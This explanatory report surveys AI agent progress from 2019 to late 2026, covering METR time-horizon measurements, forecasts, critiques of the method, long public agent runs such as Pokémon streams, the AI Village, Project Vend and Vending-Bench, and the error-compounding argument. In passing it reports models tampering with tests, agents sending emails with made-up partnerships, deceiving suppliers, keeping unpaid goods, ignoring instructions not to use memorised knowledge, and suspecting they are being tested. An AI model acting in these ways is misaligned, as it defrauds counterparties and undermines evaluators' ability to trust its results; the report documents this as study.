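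An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can do a professional's full day of work. METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas employees know their own projects. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of METR's own software changes. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If those ratios held for longer work, a 12-hour time horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work by someone who knows the code.

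An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again will often produce the same result, so knowing which tasks the agent can do is more useful to an employer than knowing its average success rate.

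### The record from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues at METR measured 12 leading models. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. They doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, but steady doubling fitted the data much better than either.

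The researchers also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 happened because it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, a problem that had also ruined many runs of ReAct and Auto-GPT. Only 2 of o1's 32 failures had this cause. Its most common fault was giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

The table brings together figures from several versions of METR's test, so small differences between rows mean little.

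| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1½ to 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

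By the summer of 2025, the doubling time seemed to be getting shorter. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt still thought progress in 2025 was not much faster than before. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that and was only modestly ahead of earlier models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed Grok 4, the previous leader, at 1 hour 50 minutes and o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes.

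In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, with more long ones and without some it had found to be flawed. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short forum summary, the doubling time for growth since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, so the one-fifth fall in doubling time can't be attributed to either change alone.

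METR next added Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February, and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. The corrected time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might be no better than Opus 4.5 or might already handle more than a week's work. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

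METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figures in the table roughly agree. If a work week is 40 hours, task length grew 7.5-fold in the ten months from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling every three and a half months.

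### Three-fold or ten-fold a year

Doubling times can make a large change in pace look small. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

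Over three years, a doubling time of seven months gives about 35-fold growth, and one of 3.6 months gives about 1,000-fold growth.

Some independent evidence suggests that progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the January revision, compared METR's results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score without using how long tasks take humans. Progress on that index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

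The post attributed much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which companies were expanding quickly from a small base. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer multiply it as easily. The reasoning is sensible, but METR's results had not shown a slowdown by November 2026. The post had estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and the later figure was 3.6.

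Kwa and colleagues used a month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because Richard Ngo had proposed defining AGI by the length of task it could do. Extending their trend, in which task length doubled every seven months, gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching that milestone. A model that can finish 40-hour tasks needs only about two more doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take until the spring of 2027 at the most recent pace.

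### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published a forecast of time horizons on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

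Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was half the forecast's median, but one more doubling would reach it, with ten months left in the year. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally because the measurement was so uncertain. But of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

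The November result, a work week, falls between the two forecasts. It is well above 24 hours and about equal to the 80th percentile from January. If GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, growth at the measured pace would bring the best models to roughly 80 hours by the end of December, so the March guess looks somewhat too high. METR's new tasks differ enough from the old ones that this comparison is only loose.

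In January, a professional forecaster who was watching the data closely made a forecast that proved too low, even though she had deliberately allowed for faster growth. Her March forecast, made with one more data point, may have been too high.

### Too few long tasks

METR has many tasks that take minutes but only 19 that take more than eight hours, so a handful of results can greatly change a leading model's time horizon. This is largely why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

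Kwa and colleagues' answer to this works well for the long-run trend. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's time horizon will be too high by a similar factor. That doesn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how long they take to double. They were therefore more confident about the trend than about any particular model's horizon.

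This answer is less convincing for 2026. The newest models pass nearly all the short tasks, so their time horizons depend on the few long ones. An error in those long tasks would hardly affect the 2020 models, so it could change the recent slope as well as the level. METR added longer tasks in November to address this, but they are expensive to time. Timing three people on one 40-hour task would mean paying for three weeks of work in total, and some of them might fail.

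### Estimated human times

METR has increasingly had to estimate how long tasks take humans. In the original set, 21 tasks lacked human timings. In the January 2026 set, experts estimated the time for 29% of the 228 tasks, because METR had no human timing for them or too few successful attempts to trust the timing. Faisal reports that by November most of the times in the new set were estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters by carrying it through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, because every one would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow by about as much as one person typically differs from another.

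METR's method also leaves out people who failed. They would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. If it did, long tasks would look too short compared with short ones, and time horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. The estimates for long tasks could also be too high. If experts guessed 40 hours for jobs that would take 20, the latest models' time horizons would look twice as long as they are. The check used the older data, so it doesn't settle how accurate the November estimates are.

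### Cheating and memorised answers

When a program scores the tasks, an agent can pass by fooling the program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to tamper with tests. If it did so here, it would pass tasks it hadn't completed, and its time horizon would partly measure its ability to cheat.

METR looks for cheating after every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review each flagged run before deciding whether to change its score. This review is one reason a measurement takes at least a week or two, although the runs should need only about a day. It should catch crude tricks such as editing a test, but it could miss cheating that looks like honest work, and models may get better at that.

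Memorised answers led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified, but they are probably a less serious problem here. METR keeps some of its tasks private and forbids the outside companies that run open models for it from retaining any data. AI developers can still train their models on similar work, though, and coding is the skill they most want to improve. Such training produces real skill, but models may improve more on METR's tasks than on other work.

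### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and definite results, while ordinary work often has neither. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as scarce resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

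This suggests that a messy task is like a longer clean one. If so, the same growth should let agents finish messy tasks, but later than clean ones of the same length. This evidence is limited because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. Agents also did worse on Kinniment and colleagues' November tasks that call for judgement than on their coding tasks.

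The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend to the same models gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for an employee.

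Part of Naam's gap may come from how the figures were produced. METR had not measured these models directly, so Naam estimated their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the companies based their task times on how long their own experienced staff take, the difference between insiders and contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Even a factor of 18 would leave some of the gap unexplained, and messiness is the most likely cause of the rest.

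Naam's finding about growth is harder to reconcile with METR's, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, messy work differs from clean work in more than length, and agents will take much longer to master it than METR's doubling time suggests. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, although it comes from the kind of work that matters most to an employer.

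### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data for 26 AIs. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from how long it takes humans and which AIs had solved it, and let the effect of a doubling vary where the data required it.

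The relation was close to METR's straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so on average a 25-minute task was barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. A small improvement could move a model a long way along the flat part of the curve. For some models, the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

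Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. They scored each AI's ability without converting difficulty into human time. After they rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of how able each model was at software tasks, but a less exact record of how many minutes of work it could do.

They also warned that difficulty could again barely rise, or rise steeply, with task length beyond the range of the old tasks, which stopped at about 30 hours. If it barely rises between one day and one week, models could cross that range with little real improvement. If it rises steeply, growth could appear to stall while models were still getting better. METR's November figures lie in this range, and the reanalysis came out too early to include them.

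The shape of the curve is also a choice and isn't based on a theory of why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared its curve with one in which success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in closely similar ways and gave time horizons of a similar order of magnitude, so the choice matters little for comparing models. This agreement is less useful for explaining why agents fail more on longer tasks, which would help to predict how they perform beyond the measured range.

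### Other kinds of work

METR has applied its method to other fields and found that time horizons differ widely between them but have grown similarly. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a one-day time horizon in software might have one of a few minutes in another field.

OSWorld gives a rough idea of the difference for ordinary office software. The best agents first completed half of its two-minute tasks sometime between January and October 2025, and the best agent completed 44% of OSWorld 2.0's 1.6-hour tasks in August 2026. If these are points on one trend, the time horizon for this work rose from about two minutes to nearly an hour and a half, doubling every two to three and a half months. That rate is very uncertain because the two tests timed different kinds of people and differ in more than task length.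 The latest time horizon is more informative than the rate, and it is less than a tenth of the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for software three months earlier.

The match between fields can also be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days, which they suspected was partly an artefact. The estimated times assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and were especially short for the easiest problems. This would make early, weak models look even weaker and exaggerate later growth.

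A time horizon is only useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and in some fields they aren't. METR found little connection between the two for questions about videos. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long film, even if the question about it is simple. Nguyen and Fithian note that a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues also found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The claim that growth is similar everywhere therefore applies only to fields where the measure makes sense, and those may not be representative of all work.

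### Is a month of work a single task?

The measure also has problems with the longest tasks. METR counts something as one task only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system for several hours counts as a single task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried.

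Cotra doubts that many very long tasks are single tasks in this sense. Someone who spends an hour fixing a bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a month's work on an online shop is easier to divide, since one person can build the checkout and another the inventory. Work that would take one person years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception.

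If this is right, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size. Some agents would plan and divide the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep good records. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, since people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a list of tickets can't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

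Dividing the work succeeded for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where agents could prove small statements separately, and for Carlini's compiler, where tests could check each part. Agents can therefore finish some projects much longer than their time horizon, and the horizon is a better guide to work that nobody knows how to divide.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring large projects by the calendar time a team of people would need. By that measure, a project that would take one person ten years counts as two months of work if a large team could finish it in that time.

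## 2025 and 2026: agents run in public for weeks at a time

In METR's tests, every attempt starts from scratch. An agent that works for weeks has to rely on notes it wrote earlier and repair its own mistakes, and the people it deals with may help it or try to trick it. Since early 2025, several groups have let agents run in public under these conditions to play the video game *Pokémon*, pursue open-ended goals on the internet and run small shops.

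### Connecting a model to Pokémon

David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began connecting Claude to *Pokémon Red* as a side project in mid-2024. He wanted to see how it handled very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges by beating gym leaders, and finishes with a cave of boulder puzzles and a series of hard battles. A person needs about 25 hours to complete the game. A player who is beaten in a battle loses only money and time, so an agent can keep trying.

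In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze used published code and descriptions to work out how the scaffold operated. The scaffold sent Claude a screenshot and some facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position, then pressed the buttons Claude chose. Claude could also keep notes and use a navigation tool, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic and helped maintain the notes.

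Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to draw a large audience, played Pokemon Red badly. It spent dozens of hours trying to leave one town, Cerulean City. GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes how it finally found its way through a house towards the exit, then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the town.

In spring 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream with Gemini 2.5 Pro and *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game. Gemini finished in May, after more than 800 hours. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warned that the two models were playing under different conditions, partly because Zhang changed the scaffold during the run. He also sometimes stepped in to limit the use of an escape item or correct a glitch, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*.

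In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his own account of the project, Zhang promised not to interrupt the second run. That run is useful to compare with Claude's because the two models took almost the same number of actions.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot | Screenshot with a grid over it |
| Finding the way | Navigation tool | Map of explored areas, data on which squares are walkable, and a helper agent that planned routes |
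| Memory | Notes, with a critic | A summary about every 100 actions |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | A separate helper agent |
| Result | Three badges in about 35,000 actions | Whole game in 36,801 actions |

Gemini's figures are far better than Claude's, but Zhang had given it help with the things these models found hardest, and the results can't separate his work from the model's. He later removed most of that help. The forum post *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that by about March 2026, Gemini had finished the game with a scaffold comparable to Claude's, though it could still write programs to plan its routes. This was about ten months after its first finish, with the rich scaffold. Claude finished in May 2026, a year after Gemini's first finish and about two months after its finish with the comparable scaffold.

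OpenAI's models played on a separate stream, where o3 finished *Red* in about 18,000 steps and GPT-5 finished it in about 6,500 in August 2025. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argued that Claude's stream was the best test of the model itself, because the projects for other companies' models gave them significantly more help. In September 2026, Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model, finished *Red* in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev picked its moves from a list of choices and that Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. That coaching makes it hard to credit the result to either system alone.

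### Stuck for weeks in one building

Later Claude models travelled much faster but still got stuck in a few places. Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building, and more than 50,000 to get through it. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless and often mistook the card for an unimportant character. It later spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers, writing its mistakes into its notes. Together, the two buildings took more than five times as many steps as reaching Silph Co. had.

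Opus 4.6, which replaced it in February 2026, took 30,000 steps to reach the puzzles near the end, where the player has to push each boulder onto a floor switch, and stayed there for months. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributed the trouble to poor vision, but a viewer pointed out in the comments that the model could detect the switch as an odd-looking tile and usually classified it as decoration. It had once written a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

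Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game. By then, Hershey had given Claude tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and let it press more buttons in each step. The zoom tool did not matter for the switches, but the longer button sequences make the step counts hard to compare. One commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 had needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody has run the older models on the new scaffold to check, because each run is long and expensive.

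In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots, with no maps or information from the game's memory. The company did not say how many steps or attempts it took. To try to replicate the result, a blogger called qingze wrote a scaffold of about 800 lines that supplied only the current screen and the model's own notes. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. qingze concluded that finishing the game was now a question of budget, but the places that had stopped earlier Claude models for weeks all come much later in the game.

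The logs also show that Fable 5 remembered the game from its training. It wrote down which city to visit and what to collect there 141 turns before it received the item, despite instructions not to rely on such knowledge. Gemini also benefited in 2025 from recalling the exit from Cerulean City that had taken Claude so long to find. An agent starting a new job at a company has no walkthrough to remember, so finishing *Pokémon* probably makes a model look better at finding its way in unfamiliar settings than it is.

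### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the website AI Digest, gives agents goals in the real world. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers the first nine months, from April to December 2025, when 19 models worked on 16 goals. The agents ran for two hours every weekday at first and about four later, and spent 20 to 80 hours on each goal.

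| Goal | Outcome | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $2,000 | People in the chat helped |
| Organise an event | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco | People in the chat helped |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 | The organisers closed the chat to people midway |
| Run an experiment | 39 participants | The design had no control condition |
| Build an audience for a newsletter | 98 subscribers in a week for the best agent | Viewers of the project were often the readers |

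The agents completed real tasks and needed less help as the year went on. But the amounts are small for so many hours of work, and much of the money and attention came from people who were already watching. A repeat of the fundraiser in 2026 supports this reading, because its result depended more on the audience than on the models' ability. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer models, working without people in the chat, made several websites and a promotional video but raised only $510. Fewer people were following them, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

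The agents' behaviour is a better guide to their progress. In the spring of 2025, they often invented information, got stuck or drifted off task within minutes or hours. By winter they stayed on task longer, but they often became less effective once they had done the obvious things. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight of each.

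Faster work wasn't always better. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game sites, and most of the emails contained made-up claims, such as nonexistent partnerships. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also invented many of the addresses. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let a chess program choose their moves.

Tekofsky calls the project an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so a habit may come from something that happened to that copy rather than from the model itself. The agents affect one another, and a strong agent can lose a day because of a weak one's mistake. When the organisers gave some of the same goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole Village.

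### Claude's shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in early 2025. They named it Claudius and told it to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, which included a notes tool, web search and a way to message customers through the office chat system. Claudius set prices too low, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account it had made up, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. On 1 April it insisted it was a person in a blazer who could deliver orders by hand.

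The shop did better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a request, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

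A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the business may have started making money in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. An agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise helped more, because it took over a separate job from Claudius.

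We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were also growing tired of haggling for discounts. Employees who kept trying could still fool the agents. One nearly got them to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Futurism reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

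The AI shopkeepers also relied on people for some of the work. Claudius could not pay for anything without a person's help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven such machines, says that the agents made all the business decisions, while the company helped with orders and restocked the shelves for a fee.

### The simulated vending machine

A simulation avoids some of these problems because the customers and suppliers are software and every model gets the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, a job made up of very simple tasks, to isolate the ability to keep doing a job over time. They found that performance often deteriorated over long runs.

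The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers by email, bargains with them, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol had made $14,428. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, so the decline that Backlund and Petersson had seen was no longer their main problem, but they were still poor at business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as Astra, though Andon Labs calculated this figure without having a person play.

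A newer model doesn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $2,000 less than Opus 5. All three models in that test also deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might stop delivering or sue, so some tactics that make money in the simulation may not work outside it. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with several vending sites, adds that it's hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed.

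Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up a business and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total, and all had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. New businesses often lose money at first, so this may change, but so few sales suggest that the agents were struggling to attract customers.

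### False notes

The worst failures in all three settings involved an agent acting on a false record of its own past, largely because the scaffold replaces old material with summaries and notes during a long run. The *Pokémon* scaffold by qingze discards old screenshots every 20 turns but shows the model its notes on every turn, so a mistaken note can outlast the evidence against it. In an early test, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and acted on the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

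Such a mistake can spread through a group of agents. While the Village was planning its event, o3 began to treat a nonexistent list of 93 contacts as real. The other agents went along with it, and each wasted more than eight hours on the list. o3 often filled gaps with made-up data and later treated that data as real.

Models from late 2025 onwards invent less, but summarising can still distort accurate information in their memory. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 made a sensible note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents on them were only talking to themselves. When it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the risk that other agents will pick up a false record, document it and base decisions on it.

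The remedies that helped most worked without improving the agent's memory. qingze told the model to treat its notes as guesses and test them again. Anthropic made the purchase price of every item visible to Claudius, so the agent no longer had to rely on its memory of what it had paid.

### Losing the goal and failing to recover

Agents have become much better at noticing they are stuck. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It decided it was trapped and published a plea for help. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept working through setbacks. In *Pokémon*, Opus 4.7 gave up failed approaches sooner than Opus 4.5 had, although it sometimes left a puzzle it could have solved and wasted time travelling back.

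Agents still drift from their goals, but in different ways than before. o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, in some cases for weeks. Claudius and its chief executive sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions. In the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history to monitor events, and Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. Unlike Auto-GPT, neither agent was repeating a failed action, but neither activity raised much money.

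Some recent models also suspect that their surroundings aren't real. Gemini 3 Pro gave the date in the Village as a day "in this simulation", though the Village isn't one. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly suspected that Vending-Bench 2 was a simulation, but the suspicion hurt its performance. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, the model recalled reading about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It bargained weakly, placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

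### Long runs and time horizons

These runs and METR's measurements both show that agents improved quickly between early 2025 and late 2026, but the two differ on what a given model can do. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, yet it spent months on boulder puzzles that children solve. Each puzzle is short, and the model failed because it misjudged what it saw, not because the whole game takes longer than 12 hours. A software time horizon is a poor guide to *Pokémon*, which depends on vision and a sense of space, both weak points for these models.

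The ranking of models also differs between tasks. Fable 5.2 led the faster of the two Fermat projects, but in the same month 11 other models did better than it at running a vending machine. Lean could check each step of the proof, while a bad decision in the vending business may not show up in the bank balance until weeks later.

The pace is harder to compare. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while the best balance on Vending-Bench 2 has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. At that rate, the leading model would need almost five more years to reach Andon Labs' estimate for a good human strategy. But dollars don't measure difficulty. A single vending machine's sales are limited, and a model that learned to bargain properly could gain several thousand dollars at once.

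*Pokémon* is also more forgiving than METR's tests in one way, because the agent can fail hundreds of times and still finish. Opus 4.5 found the key it needed in the mansion after 112,000 steps. METR and most employers would count an attempt that ran out of time as a failure.

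## The reliability argument: do errors compound?

Many jobs leave less room for error than playing *Pokémon*. An agent that pays a company's invoices, for example, has to be right nearly every time. An agent's reliability lag is the time it takes to go from succeeding at a task sometimes to succeeding nearly every time. Since 2023, several well-known researchers have argued that this lag would hold agents back, though they disagreed about how much.

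LeCun made the strongest claim at a New York University debate in March 2023, where he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun argued that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so the chance that the whole answer is right falls exponentially with its length. He accepted that training could make the errors rarer, but thought only a different kind of model could eliminate the problem. The slide included an important condition, "assuming independence of errors", which is quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

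Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a milder claim in August 2024. They wrote that a system that gets a task right 90% of the time is capable but not reliable, and that the methods that reach 90% are unlikely to reach 100%. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared agents to self-driving cars, which improved slowly because developers had to learn from gradually wider use on real roads.

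Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar comparison in October 2025 in Patel's interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He predicted a "decade of agents" in reply to people promising a year of them. He described progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. A Waymo car had given him a perfect drive in about 2014, and he still didn't consider self-driving finished. He thought agents' problems were solvable, and some that he listed, such as their inability to keep learning, had more to do with missing abilities than with unreliability.

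These arguments mix the claims that a lag exists, that it is built into language models, and that it isn't shrinking. Only LeCun's argument depends on the lag being built in.

### The calculation

The usual calculation has four premises. Long tasks need many steps. Each step can fail. The failures are independent and equally likely throughout the task. Nothing repairs a failure once it has happened. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is then

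P(success) = *p*ⁿ.

With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

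*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the mathematics is sound. The dispute is about whether real errors behave this way.

Even if they do, the formula gives no reason to expect slow progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to find how long a task an agent can do at a required success rate *s*:

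length = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

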